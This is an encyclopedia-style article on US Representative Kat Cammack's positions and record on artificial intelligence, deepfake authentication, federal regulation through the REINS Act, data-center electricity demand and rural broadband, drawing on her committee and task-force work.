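# Kat Cammack on artificial intelligence, energy and regulation

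## From congressional aide to the Energy and Commerce Committee, 2012 to 2023

Kat Cammack (born February 16, 1988) is a Republican who has represented Florida's 3rd congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 3, 2021. She sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose responsibilities include energy, telecommunications, consumer protection and health, and therefore much of what Congress might do about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024, House leaders appointed her to the AI task force, a bipartisan group of 24 members.

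Her views on AI matter mainly because of those seats. She has no technical training and does not chair the committee, but she has a vote on it, and many of the House's bills on AI, personal data and electricity pass through it. She also came to the subject with a settled position on regulation in general. Since 2021 she has sponsored the REINS Act in the House, a bill to stop federal agencies from putting major rules into force without a vote of Congress.

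Cammack worked for Ted Yoho, the Republican who held her House seat before her, from 2012 to 2020, mostly as his deputy chief of staff, according to the U.S. House of Representatives biography *CAMMACK, Kat*. She earned a bachelor's degree from Metropolitan State University of Denver in 2011 and a master's from the Naval War College in 2018. Yoho retired after four terms, as he had promised, and Cammack won the open seat in 2020 with 57.1 percent of the vote.

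### Elections and district

She won again with 62.5 percent in 2022 and 61.6 percent in 2024. In 2026 she faced the Democrat Seth Harp, whose place on the November ballot Sarabia (2026) reported in *Seth Harp to challenge Kat Cammack for Florida's 3rd Congressional District* on the night of the August primary. The Associated Press projected Cammack's victory on November 3, 2026 (Montalto, 2026, *Kat Cammack wins reelection, AP projects*). She took 55.1 percent to Harp's 43.0. Her 12-point margin was the narrowest of her four wins and about half her margin in 2024, when the district had the same boundaries. Donald Trump carried the district by 21 points in 2024, so the seat is still fairly safe by House standards.

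The district covers 3,844 square miles of north central Florida, including all or most of twelve counties, and has about 844,000 people. Its largest city is Gainesville, home of the University of Florida, and the district extends south to the northern suburbs of Ocala. About 29 percent of the population is rural, compared with roughly a fifth nationally. The rest of the district is small towns, farms and forest, where fast internet service became a political issue before AI did.

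### Committee seats

In her first term, Cammack served on the Agriculture and Homeland Security committees and on a temporary committee on economic disparity. She moved to Energy and Commerce at the start of her second term. On January 11, 2023, the Republican Steering Committee, which assigns the party's committee seats, chose her as one of nine new Republican members. Axios published the list the same day in *GOP fills out Ways and Means, E&C, Appropriations rosters* (2023). The House made the choice formal on January 25 by adopting House Resolution 56 without objection, according to the Congressional Record's *Electing Members to Certain Standing Committees of the House of Representatives* (2023).

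In *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Announces Selection To The Coveted House Committee* (2023), published by her office, Kat Cammack listed internet access, the security of the electric grid, the opioid crisis and "holding big tech accountable" as her reasons for wanting the seat. She did not list AI, although ChatGPT had been public for six weeks. She also said the committee accounts for nearly 80 percent of the bills that pass the House. Her office gave no count to support this, so the figure is best read as a sign of how much members prize the seat.

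Her assignments since 2021 are as follows.

| Congress | Energy and Commerce subcommittees | Other committees and subcommittees |
|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2023) | Not yet a member | Homeland Security: Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery (ranking member). Agriculture: Commodity Exchanges, Energy, and Credit; Nutrition, Oversight, and Department Operations. Select Committee on Economic Disparity and Fairness in Growth |
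| 118th (2023–2025) | Communications and Technology; Innovation, Data, and Commerce; Oversight and Investigations | Agriculture: Conservation, Research, and Biotechnology. Panel on the Weaponization of the Federal Government |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Communications and Technology; Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade; Health | Agriculture: Commodity Markets, Digital Assets, and Rural Development |

The sources for the table vary in quality. For Kat Cammack's first term, the Agriculture seats come from the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *List of Standing Committees and Select Committees and Their Subcommittees* (2022), and her post as lead Republican on a Homeland Security subcommittee comes from her office's page *Committees and Caucuses*. The subcommittees of 2023 to 2025 come from Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, and the Weaponization panel comes from ProPublica, a news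 organization. For the current Congress, her office's *Rep. Cammack Announces Her Energy & Commerce Committee Subcommittee Assignments* (2025) lists the three Energy and Commerce panels. Hearing records from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce confirm two of them, Commerce and Communications. The Agriculture panel comes from Legisletter's *Representative Katherine Cammack, Republican from Florida*.

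Cammack does not appear to have sat on Energy and Commerce's subcommittee on energy. Her own list of January 2025 and Vote Smart's list for the previous Congress both omit it, and she is not on the subcommittee's roster as it appeared in July 2026 on wtfvote.us, a site that collects such rosters. (The Agriculture panel she sat on in her first term had "Energy" in its title but belonged to a different committee.) The energy subcommittee matters for AI because the data centers that train and run AI models need a large, steady supply of electricity. The committee's *A Resolution*, which divided up its work for 2023 to 2025, gave the subcommittee power generation, transmission, reliability and rate-setting, which are the first subjects a data center raises.

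Her seats do cover most of the rest. Under the same resolution, Communications and Technology handled broadband, radio spectrum, and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Innovation, Data, and Commerce handled consumer privacy, data security, product liability, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. In 2025 the committee renamed the second panel Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, and Cammack stayed on it. A bill on how AI companies may use people's data, or what they owe customers harmed by their products, would normally start there.

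### What the committee can do about AI

The Speaker refers each new bill to the committee or committees that handle its subjects, and most bills never leave committee. Whether a bill advances from Energy and Commerce depends heavily on the chairman, who has been Brett Guthrie of Kentucky since 2025.

A chairman who wants to pursue a subject usually starts with a hearing, at which members question witnesses from companies, agencies and universities. Hearings put arguments on the record and let members test a position before voting on it, but they don't change the law. In April 2026, for instance, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce announced a hearing on the supply of semiconductors, the chips on which AI runs, in a notice on its *Committee Members* page. A year earlier, its Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee had held a hearing on AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican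 who had chaired the AI task force, warned there that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, according to the committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

The text of a bill changes at the next stage, the markup. Members propose amendments, debate them and vote, often in a subcommittee first and then in the full committee, which decides whether to report the bill to the House. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026) for the week of June 22 listed eight bills on electricity and pipeline safety for markup in the energy subcommittee. Cammack was not a member of that subcommittee, so she would have had a vote only when the bills came before the full committee.

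The party split on the full committee gives an ordinary member some leverage. The Clerk of the House of Representatives, in *Committee on Energy and Commerce*, lists 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, and ranks Cammack 18th among the Republicans in seniority. If everyone votes and all the Democrats oppose a motion, three Republicans can defeat it by joining them, because a 27–27 tie fails. Cammack can therefore help defeat a bill or bargain over its wording, but she cannot make the chairman schedule one.

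Once the committee reports a bill, party leaders decide whether and when the House takes it up. If the House passes it, the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it. The committee can also, without any new law, demand documents and testimony from the agencies it oversees and investigate companies in the industries it covers.

Much of the committee's argument over AI concerns federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Suppose Florida required chatbots to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine, and Georgia required a reminder every ten minutes. If Congress then required one notice at the start of each conversation and barred states from enforcing any different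 rule, companies would follow the federal rule in both states, even if the state laws stayed on the books. If Congress instead made its notice a minimum, both states could enforce their stricter rules. Cammack's later votes on state AI laws concerned whether and how far to preempt them.

### The REINS Act

On March 10, 2021, two months into her first term, Cammack announced the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act, or REINS Act, with more than half of the House Republicans as original cosponsors. Republicans had already been pursuing the idea for a decade. According to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*, the House had passed every version from the 112th Congress, which began in 2011, to the 115th, but none had advanced beyond committee approval in the Senate. Cammack has continued to pursue the legislation in every Congress since.

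The bill concerns rules: the binding regulations that agencies write under powers Congress has given them. Today a new major rule takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution to block it. The REINS Act would turn that default around. Kat Cammack's office, in *Congresswoman Kat Cammack (R-FL-03) Announces Introduction Of REINS Act* (2021), set out three ways for a rule to count as major:

- an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year;
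- a major increase in costs or prices for consumers, industries, government agencies or regions;
- significant adverse effects on competition, employment, investment, productivity, innovation or the ability of American firms to compete with foreign ones.

Any one of the three is enough. Under the current version, H.R. 142, a rule would then go through these steps, which combine the bill summaries of LegiPlex, in *Kat Cammack Authored & Sponsored Legislation*, and PolicyRisk:

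1. The agency publishes the data behind the rule. It sends the rule to Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. With it go an analysis of costs, benefits and jobs and a label, major or nonmajor, with reasons.
2. The GAO has 15 calendar days to tell the relevant committees whether the agency followed the required steps and whether the rule puts new limits on private activity.
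3. A nonmajor rule can take effect much as it does now, and Congress keeps its power to strike it down.
4. A major rule waits. The House and the Senate must both pass a joint resolution approving it, and the president must sign that resolution like any other law.
5. If either chamber votes no, or never votes, the rule does not take effect.

According to *HR-277-118*, a machine-written summary of the bill, the 2023 version would also require Congress to review and approve at least 20 percent of the agency rules already in force.

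That version, H.R. 277, has come closest to becoming law. Cammack introduced it on January 11, 2023, the day she won her place on Energy and Commerce, and the House passed it on June 14 by 221 votes to 210. ProPublica's page *H.R.277* shows that all 182 cosponsors were Republicans and lists no major action after the bill reached the Senate calendar a week after the vote. She introduced the bill again on the first day of the next Congress, in January 2025. That April she introduced a narrower bill, the Reclaim the Reins Act, and the House Judiciary Committee added its text to the committee's part of the Republican budget package. *Rep. Cammack's REINS Act Included In Budget Reconciliation Plans* (2025), published by her office, says the included part would require Congress to approve major rules "that affect spending". The limit probably reflects the Senate's rules for such packages, which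 exclude provisions with little bearing on the budget.

Cammack's case for the bill is constitutional. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and she regards a regulation that costs the economy $100 million a year as legislation. The bill, she argued in 2021, would ensure that "Congress is the only lawmaker in the United States". Voters can remove a representative who backs a bad rule, but not the official who drafts one. She presented the principle as binding on presidents of either party, and her record gives that some support, since she introduced the Reclaim the Reins Act under a Republican president. In *Dr. Rand Paul and Rep. Kat Cammack Introduce REINS Act* (2024), published by Paul's office, the bill's sponsors linked it to the Supreme Court's decision that year to end Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading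 of an unclear law.

The main objection concerns the fifth step, under which either chamber could kill a rule by doing nothing, even a rule that an earlier Congress had ordered the agency to write. Agencies issue dozens of major rules in a typical year, many of them technical, and Congress often fails to pass its own spending bills on time. It delegated the work because it lacks the time and specialists to do it. Supporters can reply that a rule should not bind anyone if it cannot win a majority in both chambers. That is a good answer when Congress has considered a rule and disliked it, but a much weaker one when a rule lapses because nobody found time for a vote, and the bill does not distinguish between the two cases.

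The REINS Act would apply to federal AI rules, though Cammack's 2021 announcement of the bill did not mention AI. If Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to write safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, those rules would count as major if compliance cost $100 million a year, which it easily could, or if they harmed innovation, as opponents could argue. Both chambers would then have to vote again to approve the rules before they took effect, and once more each time the commission made a major change to keep up with the technology. State legislatures would not need this approval for their own AI laws, because the act applies only to federal agencies.

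## The House AI task force, 2024

Cammack received her first formal assignment on AI, a seat on the House AI task force, thirteen months after she joined Energy and Commerce. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on February 20, 2024, and appointed twelve members each. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, was the chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who majored in computer science, was the co-chair.

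Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) listed Cammack among the task force's twelve Republicans, four of whom came from Florida. The two House leaders drew the members from the committees that handle AI-related subjects, and Johnson said the members had expertise in AI. Neither leader explained individual choices, but Cammack has no technical background, so her committee seat is the likelier reason for her selection. The member list in her own office's announcement, as reprinted in Alachua Chronicle's *Congresswoman Kat Cammack appointed to new House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, left out both Cammack and her Florida colleague Neal Dunn, though the Speaker's list includes them.

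Johnson and Jeffries asked the task force for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, written in consultation with the regular committees. The task force could not amend bills or send them to the House floor, so any proposal would have to go through a committee such as Energy and Commerce. On a normal House committee the majority can outvote the minority, but the task force was evenly split, so neither party could carry a contested recommendation alone.

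When she was appointed to the task force, Cammack said Congress needed to know "the capabilities and dangers" of AI. She hoped "to protect constitutional freedoms and national security without stifling innovation". She did not say which freedoms she meant or name a measure that would protect them.

### Her 2024 interview

The task force had held a few organizational meetings when Cammack spoke to Fox News during the 2024 election campaign. She described its members as pragmatic and optimistic about AI but "not blind to the fact that there are challenges".

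Her most immediate concern was the election. She said the task force was looking at deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), disclaimers, and ways to authenticate and label AI-generated content. In support, the article cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which AI image tools produced election disinformation 41 percent of the time. Examples included pictures of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed and Donald Trump in a jail cell. The tests showed that such pictures were easy to make, but did not measure how many voters saw or believed them.

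Cammack doubted that watermarks would solve the problem. A watermark can be a visible label or a pattern, invisible to the eye, that the image generator adds and a detector can find. She said AI could already remove them and called them "just a Band-Aid". She was right that they can be removed. Cropping can cut off a visible label, and a second AI model can often erase a hidden pattern by adding a little noise to the picture and redrawing it. Watermarks also depend on the toolmaker's cooperation, and anyone running a freely downloadable model can usually switch them off. They are still useful for catching people who make no effort to hide what they did, but not determined forgers.

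She wanted a "root solution" instead, and said she and her staff were working on a framework for authenticating content with a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter. She thought this was especially important for candidates and legislators, who could have all their photos and videos authenticated.

The rest of the interview was about the AI industry. Cammack wanted to protect smaller companies' access to the market, though she named no policy to do it. The usual argument for such protection is that compliance has a large fixed cost. A $2 million audit is trivial for Google but could bankrupt a startup with ten employees. That argument supports exemptions or lighter duties for small firms. It's a weaker argument against rules for the largest developers, because those rules could exempt small firms.

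She also wanted to address bias in language models "on the front end", so that they would not push answers "to fit a political agenda". She was concerned with political slant, whereas much of the research on AI bias deals with unequal treatment by race or sex in decisions such as hiring and lending. She did not say who would remove the bias. If companies do it voluntarily, Congress has little to add, but a federal agency would have to decide which answers are politically neutral, and that would be hard to reconcile with her concern for constitutional freedoms.

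It would also be hard to reconcile with her warning in the same interview that "the worst thing government can do is stamp out innovation through overregulation", which fits the view of federal agencies behind her REINS Act. She gave no example of an AI rule that would go too far, or of one she would accept.

### How a blockchain would authenticate a campaign video

Cammack did not describe her framework in detail, but most proposals of this kind work similarly. Suppose a candidate for governor releases a 30-second video.

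1. The campaign's software makes a fingerprint of the file with a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, which fit in 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.
2. The campaign signs the fingerprint. It holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Only the private key can make the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
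3. The campaign posts the fingerprint, the signature and the time to the blockchain. Many computers hold copies of this ledger. Each new block of entries contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break all the later links.
4. A viewer's phone computes the fingerprint of the video it received, looks it up on the ledger and checks the signature with the campaign's public key.

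If the check succeeds, the viewer knows that the holder of the campaign's key signed this exact file and that the file existed by the time of the entry. If somebody changes the candidate's words, the fingerprint no longer matches.

There are two practical difficulties. Social media platforms compress uploaded videos, which changes the fingerprint of even an honest copy. Engineers can use looser fingerprints that tolerate compression, but these may also miss a small edit, such as cutting the word "not" from a sentence. The viewer also has to know that the public key belongs to the campaign. An impostor can create a pair of keys and post entries under the candidate's name, so even with a blockchain, some trusted body has to vouch for the real key.

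Even if all of this worked, a valid signature would not show whether the recorded scene is genuine. The campaign could stage an event, or generate a crowd with AI, and sign the result. The file would still pass the check, which tests only who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

The system also can't flag an unsigned fake. If an anonymous account posts a deepfake of the candidate taking a bribe, the viewer's phone finds no entry on the ledger, but it would also find none for a genuine video shot by a bystander. In 2012 a hidden camera recorded Mitt Romney telling donors that 47 percent of Americans were dependent on government. The recording was real, and Romney's campaign would never have signed it. If voters learned to distrust everything without a campaign's signature, politicians could more easily dismiss genuine recordings like that one.

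Blockchain authentication would help a newsroom check whether a clip came from a candidate's office, which is close to the use Cammack stressed. It would not "prevent mass confusion", as she hoped it would, because the most harmful fakes are unlikely to claim to come from that office.

Most of the verification comes from a digital signature, and the leading standard in 2026, Content Credentials, does not use a blockchain. It was developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and later edits, and certificate authorities vouch for the signers, as they do for websites. A blockchain could add a public timestamp that no single company controls. Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photos this way since 2025, but many devices still do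 not, and the record often disappears when a platform processes an upload or a user takes a screenshot. Signing devices can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image that lacked valid credentials.

### Her blockchain bill

Cammack later sponsored blockchain legislation, though not the framework she had described. She introduced the Deploying American Blockchains Act, H.R. 1664, on February 27, 2025, with Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored an earlier version, which the House passed in 2024.

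According to the text in the Congressional Record (2025), the bill would make the Secretary of Commerce a principal adviser to the president on blockchain. The secretary would set up a seven-year Blockchain Deployment Program and appoint advisory committees that include artists and content creators. The secretary would also encourage the development of best practices, support "authentication activities" and report to Congress each year, starting within two years of enactment. The department would develop policy on a list of issues that includes AI and fraud reduction.

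Those provisions allow work on authenticating video but don't require it. The bill sets no standard for campaign material and places no duty on AI companies or social media platforms. Under the bill, private firms need not share information with the department or adopt its best practices. In *House Passes Bipartisan Bill to Cement U.S. Leadership in Blockchain Innovation* (2025), Cammack's office said the department would develop a "comprehensive framework" for deploying the technology. That phrase overstates the bill, which sets up a program of advice and coordination.

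Cammack's speech on the House floor was mostly about competition with China. She said unclear rules were driving investment overseas and named supply chains, digital identity and fraud prevention as uses for blockchain. She did not mention deepfakes, elections or AI.

The House passed the bill with little opposition on June 23, 2025, by voice vote, which left no record of individual votes. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, supported it and said it should already have been law. Congressional leaders had included it in a bipartisan package in December 2024, but Pallone said Elon Musk had killed the package. The bill then went to the Senate, according to wtfvote.us' *Deploying American Blockchains Act of 2025*. A Senate committee approved a companion bill from Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, which was still on the calendar awaiting a vote in June 2026,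 according to wtfvote.us.

### The December 2024 report

The task force published its report on December 17, 2024, six weeks after the election that Cammack had worried about. According to Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, it is more than 250 pages long and has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters.

Seven principles guided the recommendations. The task force wanted Congress to:

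- ask whether AI makes a problem new or existing law already covers it;
- promote innovation;
- protect people against AI's risks and harms;
- help government use AI well;
- leave regulation to the agencies that already know each sector;
- proceed in steps;
- keep humans at the center of AI policy.

Under the sector principle, the Food and Drug Administration would regulate AI in medical devices and bank regulators would regulate AI in lending, instead of a new agency regulating AI everywhere. This uses existing expertise, but it fits frontier models less well, because one model can write software, give medical advice and help run a bank, and no existing agency is responsible for the model as a whole.

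The task force described the options for federal preemption without choosing among them. It found that Congress could use preemption for several purposes, including creating a uniform national market. Congress could set either a minimum or a maximum for state rules, and it could preempt some kinds of state law while leaving others alone. The task force warned that the legal and policy questions were complex and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in each sector. House Republicans went much further the following spring, when they proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

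The task force was more definite about energy. It found that AI was important to the economy and national security, that AI needed a strong power grid, and that the growth of data centers was already straining the grid. Because new power plants and transmission lines take years to build, the members wanted planning to start at once. They recommended better tracking and forecasting of data centers' electricity use, common measures of efficiency, and research on chips and algorithms that need less power. They also recommended that the customers who benefit from new infrastructure bear most of its cost. For example, if a utility built a $500 million transmission line mainly to serve one data center, the data center's owner would pay most of the cost, instead of the utility spreading it over all its customers, including households.

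The task force found that poor rural internet access was the main obstacle to using AI in farming. AI can help farmers spot crop disease in drone images or spray only the weeds in a field, but many of these tools have to send data to a remote computer. The task force also saw uses for AI in managing forests and fighting wildfires. These findings are directly relevant to Cammack's district.

Some other chapters covered subjects she had raised in her interview. The task force found that no single technical method was best for authenticating content, and so was more cautious than she had been about blockchain. It agreed that small businesses have particular trouble complying with AI rules and recommended easing their burden. It treated bias mainly as a civil rights issue, with attention to discrimination in important decisions about people, rather than one of political slant.

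The task force issued the report collectively and didn't credit passages to individual members, so it doesn't show what Cammack contributed. In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Jeffries's office listed her as a member but quoted only Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu. Lieu called the report "only the first step". The task force's term ended with that Congress in January 2025, and its recommendations passed to the regular committees, which did not have to act on them.

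## Electricity and broadband for AI, 2025 and 2026

The AI task force had urged Congress to start planning at once for AI's electricity demand. Four months later, on April 9, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, testified that US data centers would need about 90 more gigawatts within three to five years. A typical nuclear plant produces one gigawatt. Schmidt called the scale of construction "insane". The committee's transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), lists Cammack as present but contains no question from her.

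Schmidt's estimate was high. Running at full capacity all year, 90 gigawatts of data centers would use about 790 terawatt-hours, nearly a fifth of the electricity the country used in 2024. David Turk, deputy energy secretary under Biden, cited a national laboratory's forecast that all data centers, old and new, would go from using 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. The figures differ partly because Schmidt was looking as far ahead as 2030 and because data centers don't always run at full capacity.

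*The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by August 2026, utilities expected six times as much growth in peak demand by 2030 as they had three years earlier. Their forecast includes factories and homes, so it isn't directly comparable with Schmidt's. It probably also counts some data centers twice, because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site.

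### Connecting a data center

A company that wants to build a 500-megawatt data center first asks the local utility for a connection. Five hundred megawatts is about as much power as Gainesville's city-owned utility supplies to all its customers on a hot summer afternoon. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new load and check whether the failure of one line would overheat the others. They usually find that the site needs a substation and large transformers, and sometimes new high-voltage lines miles away. The company and the utility then agree on who pays, and the utility orders the equipment, which can take years to arrive.

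The utility also needs enough power to supply. New power plants need a connection study too, and Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, said at the hearing that projects in some regions wait five years for one. Many applications are speculative, and when a developer drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Long transmission lines take even longer, because landowners, counties, states and federal agencies along the route can delay them. Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron cited a 300-mile line in the Pacific Northwest that had spent almost 20 years in planning.

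Permits are only part of the delay. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said a new gas plant takes about five years, largely because of shortages of turbines and other parts, while a solar farm can be running within a year. Schmidt also favored small nuclear reactors, but he said none was operating in the United States and that even a "fast" approval took 12 years.

Solar farms need batteries or gas plants to cover the night. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, suggested that renewables could not supply the constant power data centers need. Schmidt disagreed, saying that renewables with batteries now cost roughly the same as new gas power and that he wanted more of both.

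### Who pays, and what the plants burn

Utilities normally recover the cost of new equipment from their customers over several decades. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and a substation for one data center and plans to recover it evenly over 40 years. If the data center closes after eight years, the utility still has $320 million to recover, and its other customers may have to pay it. The utility can guard against this with a long contract that requires the data center to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

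Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, submitted a Harvard Law School study by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe, who doubted that utilities keep data centers' costs off other people's bills. They cited how utilities set rates and their secret contracts with technology companies. The usual reply is that a grid has large fixed costs, so a big new customer paying its full share leaves less for everyone else to cover. That is true if the contract is strict enough to make the customer pay that share. Even then, bills can rise when demand grows faster than supply, because households and data centers compete for the same power.

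Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, objected that much of the new electricity would come from fossil fuels, and that methane, the main component of natural gas, traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. Schmidt argued for building now because AI would help invent cleaner energy later. It may, but a gas plant that opens in 2028 will emit carbon dioxide for as long as it runs. Water use is easier to reduce. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, cited a $750 million data center campus in Cedar Rapids with a cooling system that uses no water.

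### Cammack's energy record

Cammack has said much more about oil, gas and regulation than about electricity for AI. In May 2026, her office's *Energy* page had no item on data centers or nuclear power. She welcomed a $317.4 million investment by the Department of Agriculture in rural Florida's power grid, intended to give 32,000 people reliable electricity. She also argued that the "heavy hand of government" was the problem in energy, and put the number of active federal regulations at more than 1.3 million. That is probably the number of individual requirements (every "shall" and "must" in the federal code), because there are far fewer separate regulations.

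Her most concrete step was an amendment to the House's energy and water spending bill for 2024. It would have stopped the Energy Department and related agencies from completing any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more on the economy, the same threshold as in her REINS Act. But the spending bill also funds the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which writes the rules for connecting power plants to the grid. In 2023 the commission ordered grid operators to shorten connection queues by studying projects in groups and giving priority to those ready to build. A ban like Cammack's could block such a rule, because it would cover any rule with a large enough economic effect, including those that speed up construction.

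In July 2025 Cammack voted for the Republican budget law, which phased out tax credits for new wind and solar farms. Turk had testified that repealing the two main credits for clean electricity would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year. The final law kept the credits for nuclear, geothermal and batteries, so the effect is probably smaller. Taxpayers also save the cost of the credits that ended. But the law raised the price of some of the power plants that companies can build fastest, which is a drawback if the aim is to power data centers by 2030.

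Cammack has favored natural gas exports. She signed a letter against Biden's pause on new permits to export liquefied gas, and she introduced a bill on small-scale exports that she said would "further unlock our capacity for domestic production", according to her office's *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Introduces Small Scale LNG Access Act*. Turk told the committee that exports raise domestic gas prices. Gas prices matter in Florida, which gets about three-quarters of its electricity from gas. Supporters of exports answer that foreign buyers pay for drilling that otherwise wouldn't happen, which can hold prices down in the long run. Cammack does not appear to have discussed how exports would affect the gas supply for data centers.

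She has also called for more domestic oil, though not from Florida's coast. In 2022, with gasoline at record prices, she said Biden was turning to dictators instead of using the country's own capabilities (Washington Examiner, *Florida lawmaker wants to see US 'tapping capabilities' for domestic energy*). That September she criticized him for emptying the national oil reserve (Bakich, 2022, *Cammack Slams Biden Administration for Emptying SPR as Florida Recovers*).

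After the Trump administration proposed new offshore leasing in November 2025, however, she and the rest of Florida's delegation asked the president to keep the state's waters closed until 2032. Their letter cited tourism and a military test range in the Gulf, according to *Calls to Uphold 2020 Moratorium, Maintain Federal Protections for Florida's Coastline*, from Vern Buchanan's office. She seems to have been less keen to put a ban into law. Florida Daily's *Most of Florida Congressional Delegation Backs Bill to Permanently Ban Drilling* did not list her among the cosponsors of a permanent ban in 2021. ECO Magazine's *US Bipartisan Bill Introduced to Create New Offshore Drilling Moratorium for Florida* did not list her among the members who introduced a temporary ban, though she could have joined either bill later.

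Power the Future, a group that campaigns for energy production, criticized the letter's Republican signers and quoted Cammack's praise of Trump for "restoring energy dominance". The criticism is fair, because she wants more American drilling but not off the coast of her own state, but it has little bearing on AI. US power plants burn hardly any oil, and most of their gas comes from wells on land.

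### The dispute over data centers in Florida

Saunders (2025) reported in *Lawmakers delve into data centers* that Florida was late to attract large data centers, partly because of hurricanes. In 2025 the state extended a sales tax exemption for data center equipment by ten years. Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest utility, meanwhile proposed special rates for very large customers. The industry objected that electricity is often a data center's largest operating cost, according to Florida Politics' *As state lawmakers look to court data centers*.

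The legislature responded in 2026 with a law on large users of electricity, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484*, which preserves local governments' power over where data centers go. The law requires utilities' pricing plans to "reasonably ensure" that each large data center pays its own full cost of service, and a state commission has to turn that requirement into rates. PolitiFact (2026) found that the requirement did not guarantee that other customers would avoid higher bills. FPL defended the law in *Florida planned ahead on data centers* (2026) as a way to make growth "pay its own way".

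PolitiFact pointed out that the law binds the state's four largest electric utilities but not rural cooperatives or city-owned utilities. This gap matters in Cammack's district, where the city owns Gainesville's utility and cooperatives serve much of the countryside. A cooperative's customers own it and elect its board, so it has good reason to protect them. But if a small cooperative builds for a single very large customer and that customer leaves, it has few others to share the loss.

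The dispute grew during the campaign for governor. On July 20, 2026, Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed, announced a bill to require data centers to get their power and water from private sources (Brown, 2026, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water*). A data center with its own gas plant would need less from the grid, and its owner would carry more of the risk. But it would still compete with utilities for turbines and gas, and someone would have to pay for any backup connection to the grid.

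Local resistance was already widespread. At least 20 Florida counties and municipalities had passed or discussed a moratorium, according to remarks from Kathy Castor's office, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026* (2026). AEI's *Florida should welcome data centers as it does other businesses* argued that existing laws could protect consumers and that new barriers would make the state lose its advantage in technology. It cited the University of Florida's supercomputer, which is in Cammack's district but uses far less power than the data centers in dispute.

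Cammack does not appear to have taken a public side on the state law, Donalds's bill or the local moratoriums, although The American Bazaar reports that she chairs a task force on emerging technologies for the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members.

Trump had asked companies to pledge to cover the cost of their data centers' power, and by September 2026 the House had advanced a bill to write the pledge into law with overwhelming support from both parties, according to Semafor's *Britt*, an interview with Senator Katie Britt of Alabama. In July, Guthrie had released a draft package on energy permits and presented it as a way to lower electricity bills in *Chairman Guthrie Releases POWER Act to Lower Electricity Costs for American Families* (2026). Cammack does not seem to have commented on either measure.

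### Rural connections and data center fiber

On June 4, 2025, the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology held a hearing on AI, which Cammack attended. Its chairman, Richard Hudson of North Carolina, said that more data centers would require more fiber and wireless capacity. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat, stressed that tens of millions of Americans lack high-speed internet, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025). Solving one of these problems may do little to solve the other.

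A data center needs fiber-optic lines with very high capacity, preferably along two or more separate routes so that a single cut can't disconnect it. The lines connect it to other data centers and to the main internet exchanges. They can run past a farmhouse without serving it, because the farmhouse needs its own connection to a local network, and a line built for that purpose has far too little capacity for a data center.

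The connection a household or farm needs depends on the use. A typed question to a chatbot is a few kilobytes and will work on almost any connection. A drone survey of a large field might produce 20 gigabytes of images. Uploading them to a remote AI model takes about 15 hours at 3 megabits per second and a little over two hours at 20. For a sprayer that picks out weeds as it moves, sending images to a distant computer would take too long, so it runs its model on board and needs a connection mainly for updates and records. Tractors and drones also need wireless service, and therefore radio spectrum. Schmidt told the committee in April that companies holding spectrum should have to build networks with it.

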